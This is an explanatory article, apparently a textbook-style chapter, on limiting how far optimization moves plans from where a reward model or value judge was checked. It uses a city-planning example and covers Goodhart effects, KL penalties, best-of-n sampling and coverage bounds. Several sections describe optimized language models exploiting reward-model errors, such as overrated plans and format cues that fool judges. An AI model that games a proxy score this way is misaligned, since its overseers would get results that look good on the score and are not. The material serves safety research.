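# Keeping optimized plans within the region where a value judge was validated

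## Why strong search leaves the territory where a judge was checked

Keeping optimized plans within a validated region is an AI safety approach to a problem that arises whenever one system proposes plans, a second scores them, and the plan with the best score is chosen. People can check the scores only on plans they already know how to evaluate, and most of those are ordinary. A strong search tends to return unusual plans, for which nobody has measured how wrong the scores are. The methods in this family limit how far the search can move from the plans on which the scores were checked.

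A *value judge* is a model that scores plans by how good people would find them. It is usually a language model, or a reward model built on one, which outputs a number instead of text. A *plan* is whatever the score selects, whether an answer, a sequence of actions or a policy proposal. Designers mostly want the judge to predict what people would approve of on reflection, since first reactions are a poor guide to complicated plans. The most ambitious version of this idea is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a very advanced AI that would do what existing people would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast and understood themselves perfectly, so far as most of them would then agree. In March 2023, the alignment researcher Jan Leike published a proposal in *Musings on the Alignment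 Problem* for building towards that ideal with language models. Nobody can carry out the idealized reflection, so a judge can only estimate its result.

Even on familiar material, language models' guesses about people's choices range from useful to nearly worthless. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested six fine-tuned models on people's choices between policies from the programs of the Brazilian politicians Lula and Bolsonaro. All six predicted left-wing participants' choices among Lula's policies with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 71% for a rule that used only political orientation. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) reports accuracies of only 51% to 61% on 3,982 choices between policy proposals in Chile, where a coin toss would get 50%. A simple predictor based on each proposal's popularity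 did better than the models. A designer therefore has to check a judge's accuracy even on ordinary plans.

Suppose, as a running example, that a city uses a language model, the planner, to draft policy proposals. A value judge scores each draft in points, where zero means the plan is no better or worse than leaving the city as it is. City staff have checked the judge on 3,000 ordinary proposals, such as new bus lanes, parking charges and library hours. For each proposal, a panel of residents studied the likely effects and gave a considered rating, and the judge's scores came close enough to the panel's. The *validated region* is the set of plans of the kind on which the judge's scores have passed such a check. The planner then searches for high-scoring plans. It may write many drafts and keep the one with the highest score, or the city may train it, by rewarding high scores, until it normally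 writes high-scoring drafts.

### Picking the highest score also picks errors

Call the judge's score U, the *proxy score*, and call the score it should have given V, the *true value*. The error is X = U − V, so

U = V + X.

Suppose X averages zero over ordinary proposals. If the city picks one of these at random, the expected error is zero, but this no longer holds if it picks the one with the highest U. A plan can reach a high U through a high V or a large positive X, and a search based only on U can't distinguish the two. The chosen plan will usually have both a relatively high V and a positive X.

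*Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with ten options. Five are worth $10 each and five are worth −$20 each. The estimates of their value are unbiased, but the noise has a standard deviation of $2 for the good options and $100 for the bad ones. The highest estimate averages about $12 among the good options and about $96 among the bad ones, so a chooser who takes the highest estimate overall picks a bad option roughly nine times in ten. Searching harder makes this worse. With a thousand bad options instead of five, the highest estimate among them would average about $304, but that option would still be worth −$20.

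Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this effect *regressional Goodhart*. Goodhart's law is the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. In the regressional form, selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the forum post where Garrabrant first set out the categories, uses height as a proxy for basketball ability. Height helps, but a random seven-foot man in his twenties would probably play worse than the best professional, who is 6′3″.

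This failure is relatively mild. If V and X are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a plan that scores 40 points above average has an expected true value 20 points above average. The city should expect only half the apparent gain, but the highest-scoring plan is still its best bet. If some scores are noisier than others, as in the ten-option example, the remedy is to discount the noisier ones more heavily before comparing. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, think this makes regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat, but they add that the right discount is often too hard to compute and is only as good as the assumptions behind it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when errors are independent of V and very large errors are rare enough, harder optimization can even raise true value without limit. Heavy-tailed errors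 violate the second condition.

### When the relation between score and value changes

So far we have assumed that errors on unusual plans resemble errors on ordinary ones. In *extremal Goodhart* they do not, because selecting for a high score pushes the search into a region where the old relation between U and V no longer holds.

Suppose that moving x percent of road space from cars to buses has a true value of V = x − x²/50 points, and that none of the checked proposals moved more than 5 percent. A judge that scores proposals with the simple rule U = x looks accurate on these, since its error is never more than half a point. But if the planner searches over all values of x, the score keeps rising to 100 points at x = 100, where every road is closed to cars. True value peaks at 12.5 points when x is 25, returns to zero at 50 and falls to −100 at 100. *Overoptimization* means pushing a proxy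 score, here U, past the point where true value starts to fall, and experimenters have measured curves of this general shape in language models.

Manheim and Garrabrant would classify the road example as *model insufficiency*, because the judge's rule was a good approximation in the observed range, where the neglected term was small. They distinguish this from a *change in regime*, where a rule that is correct for the observed region fails beyond a boundary because something different happens there. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In the city, a parking charge might work well until the buses are full and badly after that.

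Correcting for regressional Goodhart by discounting a noisy score requires some idea of how noisy the score is. The 3,000 checked proposals provide that for similar plans, but provide very little for plans unlike them. Demski and Garrabrant compare regressional and extremal Goodhart to interpolation and extrapolation, and note that the proxy may show no sign of trouble under weak optimization. A city that got good results from its planner with a weak search would therefore have learned little about what happens with a strong one.

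*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a proxy that failed under optimization in a traffic simulator, where a few self-driving cars share the road with many human drivers. The true goal was to keep total commuting time low, and the proxy was average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. When the researchers optimized the self-driving cars for average speed alone, those cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while everyone on the ramps sat still. The true reward was about −57,400, compared with −2,300 for ordinary driving. The same paper has a case closer to a value judge. After a language model was optimized against a small reward model, its score on a larger reward model, which stood in for the truth, fell from 16.37 to 9.16.

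Hard optimization of a proxy doesn't always end badly. *The reverse Goodhart problem*, another forum post, separates two claims that people often confuse. The first, that maximizing a proxy raises true value less than maximizing true value would, is a tautology. The second, that true value eventually *falls*, need not hold for every proxy. The philosopher Sven Neth gives an example in *Against Proxy Optimization* where the result depends on the starting point. True value is happiness x plus beauty y, and limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. An optimizer that maximizes happiness alone ends up with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. That is a loss for someone who started at (3, 3), with a total of 6, but a slight gain for someone who started at (2, 2), with a total of 4. Whether the city loses likewise depends on how good its ordinary plans already were, which the staff know, and on how the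 judge errs outside the checked range, which they don't.

Some evidence on how language models handle strange input comes from *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025), which tested four models on predicting the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries. The predictions were worse for countries that appear less in training data. The researchers then gave the models made-up findings that linked life satisfaction to such things as hearing unicorn voices or having a dinosaur companion, and asked about cases worded to fall between the two. Three models' predictions shifted smoothly with the wording, while the fourth model's predictions barely changed. The study covered only four models and tested predictions of life satisfaction, not judgments of policy. But a judge that works like those three models will give a new plan a confident-looking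 score based on which familiar plans it sounds like.

### Measuring how far the search has moved

To keep a search near the plans on which the judge was checked, a designer needs to measure how far the search has moved from a *reference policy* (also called the base distribution), a trusted source of ordinary plans. For the city, this could be the planner before it was optimized against the judge. The reference policy assigns a probability to each plan. If there were only two plans, it might propose a new bus lane 90% of the time and a ban on all private cars 10% of the time. After optimization, the planner might propose each half the time.

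| Plan | Reference policy | Optimized policy | Density ratio | Contribution to KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus lane | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 | −0.29 |
| Car ban | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 0.80 |

The *density ratio* of a plan is its probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Optimization has made the car ban five times as likely and the bus lane a little over half as likely.

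The density ratio matters because it multiplies the judge's errors. Suppose the judge scores the bus lane correctly but overrates the car ban by 10 points. Its average error over the reference policy's plans is 1 point, which staff might well accept. The same judge has an average error of 5 points over the optimized policy's plans, because that policy proposes the car ban five times as often. In general, the average error under the optimized policy equals the average, over the reference policy's plans, of the density ratio times the judge's error.

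*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) condenses the ratios into one number. It is the average, over plans that the optimized policy produces, of the natural logarithm of the density ratio:

KL = Σ π(plan) × ln[π(plan) / π₀(plan)],

where π is the optimized policy and π₀ the reference policy. In the two-plan city this is 0.5 × ln(0.56) + 0.5 × ln(5), or about 0.51 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the planner proposed the car ban every time, the divergence would be ln(10), about 2.30 nats. Identical policies have a divergence of zero, and a policy that sometimes proposes a plan the reference policy never would has an infinite one.

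Both numbers measure how far the planner has moved from the source of the plans that staff checked, not whether a plan is good. A designer uses that distance as a stand-in for how far to trust the judge. Kwa and colleagues give the same reason for the KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a language model against a reward model. The penalty is meant to limit the damage from the reward model's errors.

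### A high score on a strange plan

Suppose the best ordinary proposal scores 20 points, and a long search finds a plan to scrap every bus route and run free minibuses on demand, which scores 90. That score is equally consistent with V = 90 and no error, or V = −60 and an error of 150. The staff's check rules out errors that large for ordinary proposals, but it included nothing like this plan, so the score doesn't yet show whether the minibuses would greatly benefit the city or seriously harm it.

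A cleverer prompt may not help a judge much with policies that no city has tried, because its training text about them is mostly speculation. A commenter in the forum discussion *Alignment* similarly observes that any blueprint for a working fusion power plant on today's internet must be fictional or wrong, so a model that predicts text well will predict a fabrication.

The city could reject every unfamiliar plan, which would protect it from disasters but also rule out every excellent new plan. *Goodhart's Curse* raises the further worry that very strong caution could stop a system from acting at all, or be such a nuisance that its programmers switch the caution off in cases that only look safe.

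A designer first tests the judge and chooses a reference policy. The designer can then penalize plans for their distance from that policy, sample from the best fraction of ordinary plans, or score unfamiliar plans pessimistically. Some bad plans get past the distance penalty, and a designer who uses it has to deal with them. Each method needs a limit and a way to detect plans that cross it. Staff can also extend the checked region step by step, and meanwhile they have to count the good plans that the limits rule out.

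## Testing the judge and choosing the reference policy

Before any limit on the search can help, city staff have to find out where the judge is accurate and pick a reference policy whose plans fall within that range. If they get either wrong, a planner that stays close to the reference policy may stay close to plans that the judge misjudges.

### Three sets of plans

Three sets of plans are easy to confuse. The *training plans* are the ones the judge learned to score from. The *test plans* are the ones staff used to compare the judge's scores with the panel's ratings. The *reference plans* are the ones the reference policy writes when asked for a proposal. For example, the city's judge might have learned from ten years of residents' surveys, and staff might have tested it on 3,000 proposals from the city archive. Even before any optimization, the planner might write about subjects that appear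 in neither the surveys nor the archived proposals.

High accuracy on training plans is weak evidence that a judge is reliable, because it can do worse on material it hasn't seen. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to pick the correct one of two answers to a mathematics problem. One judge was right 81.3% of the time on problems from its training data and 71.1% of the time on new problems, even though all the answers were new to it.

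Separate test plans solve that problem, but they may still differ from the reference plans. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark of ready-made answers. During training, however, the reward model scores only answers written by the current policy, and if these are very different from the benchmark answers, the measured accuracy can be misleading. The city can fix this most simply by having the unoptimized planner write the test plans. Staff then know how accurate the judge is on the same distribution from which they will measure distance.

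A test on sensible proposals also contains few terrible ones, so a judge could pass it without ever having to recognize a disaster. *Position* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, found that three such models ordered outcomes correctly 72% to 77% of the time on simple tasks like picking up and placing an object, and did worse as the tasks required finer execution. The models gave too much credit for visible progress and penalized bad behavior too little, and the paper argues that they need examples of bad behavior to learn from. The city could likewise commission some deliberately awful proposals for the test. Staff should report those results separately, because the calculation that follows only works for plans drawn at random.

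### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose staff decide in advance that a score at least 30 points above the panel's rating counts as a serious misjudgment, and they find none in 3,000 test plans. The true rate may still be above zero. If the judge seriously misjudges a fraction p of such plans, the chance of finding none in 3,000 independent draws is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, or roughly e^(−3000p). This falls to 5% when 3000p is the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. Staff can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at most

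3/3,000 = 0.1%.

After n tests with no serious misjudgment, the bound is 3/n. A single serious misjudgment among the 3,000 tests would raise the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%. The rule assumes that the panel's ratings are right and that the draws are independent, so 3,000 variations on one bus lane would provide little more evidence than a single test.

If optimization makes no plan more than C times likelier than it was in the test distribution, then the misjudged plans together can't become more than C times likelier either. The error rate after optimization is therefore at most C × 0.1%.

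| Largest density ratio C | Error bound after 3,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 300 |
| 10 | 1% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 10% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 100% (no guarantee) | 300,000 |

An ordinary search can reach the lower rows. Suppose the planner writes 100 drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. A given plan can win only if it appears among the drafts, and the chance of that is at most 100 times its chance of appearing in a single draft. So C is at most 100, the same limit as for a quantilizer that samples from the best 1% of reference plans. With 1,000 drafts, the limit on C rises to 1,000 and the bound reaches 100%, which gives staff no information.

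These are worst-case figures. The error rate reaches the bound only if optimization makes every misjudged plan C times more likely, which a random change in the planner would rarely do. But a search for high scores favors plans that the judge overrates, so without evidence, staff have little reason to expect an error rate much below the bound. The bound also limits only how often serious misjudgments happen, not how bad they are, so an error of 31 points counts the same as approving a catastrophe.

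If staff took the test plans from the archive rather than the reference policy, they have to multiply two ratios. If a plan is 10 times more likely under the reference policy than in the archive, and optimization makes it another 10 times more likely, that gives a C of 100. A plan that could never have come from the archive has no finite ratio, so the tests set no limit on the judge's errors about it.

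### Which plans the data must cover

Validating the judge for every planner that the city could conceivably end up with would take an absurd number of tests. Theorists of reinforcement learning have worked out when this is unnecessary. They use the term *coverage* for how well the data represent the plans that a policy will produce. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure it with a coefficient, which is the average density ratio over the plans that the policy produces:

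coverage coefficient of π = Σ π(plan) × [π(plan)/π₀(plan)],

where π₀ is the policy that produced the data. A low coefficient means good coverage.

In the two-plan city, the reference policy proposes the bus lane 90% of the time and the car ban 10% of the time. A policy that always proposes the bus lane has a coefficient of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and one that always proposes the car ban has a coefficient of 10. If the reference policy also proposed a third plan once in a million tries, a policy that always proposed that plan would have a coefficient of a million.

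An algorithm achieves *single-policy concentrability* if the amount of data it needs to match a good policy grows with that policy's coefficient, so a city that would be satisfied with good bus lanes needs data about bus lanes. Under *all-policy concentrability*, the amount of data needed grows with the largest coefficient of any policy the planner might adopt, which here is a million.

A city that wants bus lanes could need data about a one-in-a-million plan. If the judge overrates that plan, a planner that simply maximizes the score will choose it, and only data about the plan would reveal the mistake. Huang and colleagues explain that algorithms typically avoid this by being pessimistic, which means lowering a plan's score when there is little data about it, so the planner no longer favors the overrated rare plan. An algorithm with the single-policy guarantee does about as well as the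 best policy that the data cover well, and never does much worse than the reference policy.

Even this guarantee needs some data about the policy the city wants. Steier's (2025) survey of such results, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that when the coefficient is infinite, no method can reliably improve on the existing policy without further assumptions. It recommends estimating coverage before deployment and holding the new policy back if coverage is poor. For the city, that would mean testing the judge on more plans of the kind it hopes to adopt.

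### How much accuracy falls on unfamiliar material

Singh and colleagues sorted nine language models into a weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. They then trained judges on answers from one group and tested them on answers from both. Each test set had 2,500 pairs, each containing a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model. A judge got credit for a pair only if it picked the correct answer in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%.

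Every judge trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers, across three base models and three training methods. For the largest base model with the most elaborate method, the accuracies on new problems were:

| Judge's training | Accuracy on weaker models' answers | Accuracy on stronger models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models' answers | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Stronger models' answers | 68.5% | 71.1% |
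| None | 40.8% | 38.0% |

The untrained judge also lost almost three points on the stronger models' answers, so some of the six-point fall in the top row is probably due to harder material. The two trained judges provide better evidence that familiarity matters, because each beat the other on the kind of answer it was trained on. The evidence is weaker on a second set of questions, which covers law, psychology and a dozen other fields. There the judge trained on weaker models' answers lost only one point, less than the untrained judge did, and the judge trained on stronger models' answers did better on both kinds. Stronger models' answers may be better training material in those fields.

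Other judges have become less accurate after changes that should make no difference. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 transformations to the items of a standard test for reward models, all meant to preserve either the meaning or the ranking of the answers. In the mathematics part of the original test, every correct answer ended with the result in a box, while every incorrect one gave it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced a leading reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so part of its original accuracy had evidently come from recognizing boxes.

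When Wu and colleagues transformed the test items, the accuracy of a reward model they had trained in the standard way fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on chat items and from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning items. Some of the transformations were hostile, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of the better program, and plain paraphrasing lowered chat accuracy by only five points. Training the model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the total drop on chat, though its accuracy on the original items fell to 90.5%. The city can run a cheap version of this experiment by having staff reword the test proposals and checking whether the scores change.

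A judge doesn't always become less accurate when the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports an experiment that used a judge's scores as the reward for training a small language model on questions with known answers. The researchers checked all 25,600 answers in each training run against the answer key. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, even though nobody had calibrated the judge on that model's answers. This is encouraging, but a small model may not change much in 100 steps. The city also has no answer key for policy proposals, so staff would have to keep sending samples to the panel to track the same gap.

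### Telling whether a new plan is familiar

Staff also need to decide whether a particular plan belongs to the validated region. They can check the probability that the reference policy assigns to the plan's text. Any long document has a tiny probability, so they would compare the plan with ordinary proposals of similar length. They can also find the plan's log density ratio by taking the difference between the log-probabilities that the reference policy and the optimized policy assign to the text. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same subtraction as a common way to estimate the KL penalty during training.

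However, these probabilities depend heavily on wording. One example is the sentence "The council will withdraw all scheduled bus services from 1 March and provide free minibuses on request." No city has ever tried this policy, but a language model may well assign the sentence a fairly high probability because every phrase in it is typical of council documents. The model might also assign a very low probability to a harmless bus-lane proposal that has been clumsily translated.

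Distance in a model's internal features reflects meaning somewhat better. A language model can convert a text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, use embeddings because they consider it infeasible to estimate density ratios from raw text alone. They train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones by their embeddings, then convert its probabilities into density ratios. With equal numbers of old and new prompts, a prompt that the classifier gives a 90% probability of being new gets a ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9. But an embedding may leave out an important detail, such as whether a road closure lasts a weekend or is permanent. Some detectors measure the distance from the *average* embedding of the known texts. If half the tested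 proposals concern roads and half concern libraries, the average lies between the two groups, where there may be no tested proposals.

Disagreement among several judges can also be a warning. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that an ordinary reward model outputs a single number with no measure of uncertainty. Developers can train several and see how much their scores differ. With only five, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71%, so the warning is rough. A worse problem is that the judges may share a mistake. If all five were trained on the same surveys, they may all overrate free minibuses and give them similar scores.

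These warnings can also conflict. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), researchers compared language models they had trained with a stronger or weaker pull towards a reference policy. As the pull got stronger, the models' answers moved closer to the average of the reward model's training data, but disagreement among the reward models increased. The researchers suggest that the answers had become less varied and clustered in a region where the reward models disagreed. A city that monitored only distance would have concluded that the risk was falling and missed the rise in disagreement.

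Conformal prediction puts an error margin around each score. Staff set aside some of the tested plans, say 1,000, and sort them by the gap between the judge's score and the panel's rating. If 90% of the gaps are below 8 points, they report a new score of 40 as "32 to 48". For new plans drawn the same way as the tested ones, such intervals contain the panel's rating about 90% of the time, however the errors are distributed. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applies the method to language models that rate texts. This simplest form of the method gives every plan the same margin, so the score for a bizarre plan appears as certain as the score for an ordinary one, such as a bus lane.

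The guarantee weakens when the new material differs from the old. *CS-WCP* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) tested conformal prediction on eight language-model judges, using data from one field to predict whether the judges would be correct in another. Each prediction could be "correct", "incorrect" or both, and the target was to include the truth 90% of the time. The ordinary method did so 88.2% of the time on average, but it fell short of the target in 128 of 336 transfers between fields.

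Shihab and Afrin's own method allows for uncertainty about how the mix of inputs has changed. It raised the average to 96.2% and cut the failures to 48, but it returned an average of 1.87 of the two possible labels, so most of its predictions included both. They also prove that this is partly unavoidable. If the relation between inputs and correct labels can change in any way, a method that guarantees 90% coverage must return at least 1.8 labels on average. A new regime, as when a parking charge fills the buses, changes this relation.

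None of these methods accounts for what would happen if the city carried out the plan. A bus lane, a parking charge and a bridge closure may each be familiar, and a proposal combining them may read like hundreds of others, but together they could cut off the only hospital. Staff can ask engineers to forecast a plan's outcome and compare it with the outcomes of the tested plans. This would catch the hospital problem if the forecast is right, but an accurate forecast is hardest to ensure for the plans that most need checking.

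### Which policy to use as the reference

The archive of proposals that people have written for the city is the most trustworthy starting point. Staff know what happened after the council adopted some of them. But the archive assigns no probability to a plan that isn't in it, so the city would have to train a model to imitate it, and learned imitations have their own weaknesses. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, also note that a policy learned only from a fixed set of demonstrations is limited to what they contain, which can prevent it from improving on them.

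A pretrained language model, which has learned only to predict text, produces far more varied plans. They may draw on the experience of thousands of cities, but also on satire, fiction and crank manifestos. The 3/n rule applies to any distribution, so staff could test the judge on this one too, but they would be less likely to get through 3,000 plans without finding a serious misjudgment.

Huang and colleagues and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* both describe the typical reference policy as a pretrained model that has been fine-tuned on examples of good answers. The fine-tuned model writes more sensible plans than the pretrained one, staff can sample as many as they want to test, and its probabilities are easy to compute. But it proposes unusual plans less often, so the same limit on how much likelier a plan can become is stricter for those plans. Suppose the pretrained model proposes free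 minibuses once in 1,000 plans and the fine-tuned model once in 100,000. If staff allow no plan to become more than 100 times likelier than under the reference policy, the optimized planner can propose minibuses up to 10% of the time with the pretrained reference, but only 0.1% of the time with the fine-tuned one.

The reference policy can also change over time. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that periodically retrains the reward model to be accurate on the current policy's answers and then makes that policy the new reference. A cautious city would retest its judge after each change of reference.

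A plan inside the validated region can still be harmful, because being in the region means only that the judge scores the plan accurately. If the judge gives a harmful cut in bus services the low score it deserves, the search will avoid it. The greater danger is harm that both the panel and the judge miss, such as a parking charge that pushes traffic into a neighboring town whose residents aren't on the panel. If the reference policy often proposes such charges, no detector will flag them as unusual, and 3,000 tests against the panel's ratings won't reveal the harm. To find it, staff have to widen the panel or check what happened after earlier plans. They should then remove the harmful plans from the reference policy's training examples, because a penalty for distance from that policy would otherwise pull the planner back towards them.

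## Penalizing distance from the reference policy

Once the city has a tested judge and a reference policy, the usual way to keep the planner close to that policy is to penalize distance from it. The judge still scores each draft, but the planner loses points as its drafts become less like those of the reference policy.

### The objective and its solution

The city trains the planner to maximize

E[U] − β × KL(π‖π₀),

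where E[U] is the average score of the planner's drafts, π is the planner's policy and π₀ is the reference policy. The number β is the price of distance, in points per nat. At β = 0 only the score counts, and a very high β keeps the planner almost identical to the reference policy.

During training, after the judge scores each of the planner's drafts, the training program subtracts β times the logarithm of the draft's density ratio from the score. At β = 2, a draft that is 100 times more likely under the planner than under the reference policy loses 2 × ln(100), or about 9.2 points. A draft that is less likely under the planner than under the reference policy gains points. The average amount subtracted over the planner's drafts equals the KL penalty.

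The policy that maximizes this objective has an exact formula:

π\*(plan) = π₀(plan) × exp(U(plan)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀ × exp(U/β) over all plans, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange the formula to U = β ln(π\*/π₀) + β ln Z and substitute that for U in the objective, which becomes

β ln Z − β × KL(π‖π\*).

The planner cannot change the first term. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only if the two policies are identical, so the planner does best when π equals π\*.

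The optimized policy multiplies each plan's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the plan's score. At β = 5, a five-point lead over a rival plan multiplies a plan's odds against that rival by e (about 2.7). At β = 1, the same lead multiplies them by about 148. A plan with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, however high its score.

### An error among three plans

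Suppose the reference policy proposes an ordinary bus lane with probability 0.90, a better bus timetable with probability 0.099 and the closure of the city's main bridge with probability 0.001. The judge gives them 0, 1 and 10 points. The first two scores are right, but the 10 is a mistake, since closing the bridge would do nothing but harm. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Policy | Bus lane | Better timetable | Bridge closure | KL divergence (nats) |
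|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0 |
| β = 5 | 0.875 | 0.118 | 0.007 | 0.01 |
| β = 2 | 0.743 | 0.135 | 0.122 | 0.49 |
| β = 1 | 0.039 | 0.012 | 0.950 | 6.36 |

At β = 5 the penalty nearly suppresses the error, but at β = 1 the error dominates. The change is abrupt because the score is in an exponent. The bridge closure overtakes the bus lane once exp(10/β) exceeds 900, that is, when β falls below about 1.47.

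The safe setting also suppresses most of the real improvement. At β = 5 the planner proposes the better timetable 11.8% of the time, up from 9.9% at the start. If the judge had correctly given the bridge closure no points, the city could have set β at 0.2, and the planner would have proposed the timetable 94% of the time. With the error in place, the same setting makes the planner propose closing the bridge practically every time. Because a single β applies to both the false gain of ten points and the real gain of one, a penalty strong enough to suppress the first also suppresses the second.

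### The solution as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the formula for π\* has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, the planner's probabilities before anyone consults the judge. The factor exp(U/β) is the evidence, and π\* is the posterior. Training then amounts to variational inference, a search for the policy closest to that posterior.

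On this view, the penalty not only restrains the planner but also keeps its outputs varied. Without it, the best policy under the objective puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, a failure that Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. They stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. A city that wants several different drafts to discuss therefore has a reason to keep the penalty even if it trusts its judge.

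The Bayesian view also separates choosing a target policy from training a planner to match it. At β = 1, the target policy proposes closing the bridge 95% of the time, so a better training algorithm would only make the planner propose this more reliably.

A Bayesian would give less weight to evidence from an unreliable source, but the KL-penalized objective uses one β for every plan. At β = 1, a ten-point lead therefore counts as evidence of about 22,000 to 1, whether staff have checked thousands of similar plans or none. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers limited guidance on such settings. It also doesn't yet explain a finding they cite, that average reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

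*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the judge instead only passes or fails plans, the solution approaches the reference policy restricted to passing plans as β shrinks towards zero. Suppose the judge fails the bus lane and passes both the timetable and the bridge closure. However small β gets, the planner proposes the closure at most 0.001/0.100, or 1%, of the time, because the wrongly approved closure can't score higher than any other passing plan. The drawback is that the judge no longer distinguishes a good plan from an excellent one. The protection also disappears if β is exactly zero, since a planner that always closes the bridge then scores as well as any other that always passes.

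### What a KL budget guarantees

Staff could also set a budget of K nats for the KL divergence and ask how likely a rare disaster could become within it. Let p be the disaster's probability under the reference policy and q its probability after optimization. Sort all plans into two groups, disasters and the rest. Merging plans into groups never increases the KL divergence, so

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ K.

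The left side equals q ln(1/p) + (1 − q) ln[1/(1 − p)] − H, where H = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The middle term is never negative, so dropping it can only make the left side smaller. The entropy is at most ln 2, its value for a fair coin. Therefore

q ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

For a disaster with a reference probability of one in a million, ln(1/p) is about 13.8. A budget of 1 nat limits its new probability to 0.12, and a budget of 10 nats limits it to 0.77. These limits are close to the exact values of 0.095 and 0.76, which come from solving the original inequality numerically. A policy could therefore turn a one-in-a-million disaster into its most common proposal within a budget of 10 nats.

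The guarantee is weak because it depends on the logarithm of p. If the disaster were a thousand times rarer, at one in a billion, the limit for a budget of 1 nat would fall only from 0.12 to 0.08. After the 3,000 clean tests, a tenfold cap on the density ratio was enough to keep serious misjudgments to 1%. By the original inequality, staff would need a KL budget of about 0.014 nats to get the same 1%, far less than the 0.49 nats the three-plan city has already used at β = 2.

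Like the bound from clean tests, this is a worst-case bound and applies only to how often disasters happen. When errors have heavy tails, a few extremely overrated plans can matter out of proportion to how often they occur.

### Best-of-n sampling

The city can limit distance without training the planner. In *best-of-n sampling*, the reference policy generates n drafts for each request and the judge picks the highest-scoring one. The number n replaces β as the control on distance, except that a larger n means stronger optimization.

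The KL divergence follows from a short calculation. Suppose no two plans have the same score, and let F be the fraction of the reference policy's plans that score below a given plan. That plan wins if it appears and all n − 1 other drafts score lower, so its density ratio is n × Fⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of this is ln n + (n − 1) ln F. For a random draft, F is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so for the winner it is the largest of n such numbers, and the average of its logarithm is −1/n. The KL divergence is therefore

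ln n − (n − 1)/n.

When plans tie, as they do in the three-plan city, the divergence can only be smaller. The same three plans, with the same error, give:

| Drafts per request | KL divergence at most (nats) | Better timetable wins | Bridge closure wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 64.1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Best-of-n with ten drafts proposes the timetable most of the time and the bridge closure about 1% of the time. The KL penalty at β = 5 proposes the closure about as rarely, 0.7% of the time, but proposes the timetable only 11.8% of the time. Best-of-n does better because it uses only the ranking of the drafts, so an error of ten points has no more effect than an error of two. If the judge had rated the closure only slightly above the timetable, the two methods would have performed about equally well.

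The KL divergence overstates the risk of best-of-n. Because the density ratio can't exceed n, a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of being selected from 100 drafts. The general bound based on the KL divergence, which is 3.62 nats for 100 drafts, would allow a probability of 0.31. But the last row of the table shows that a cap on the density ratio doesn't prevent overoptimization if n is large. A thousand drafts usually include the bridge closure, and best-of-n selects it whenever it appears.

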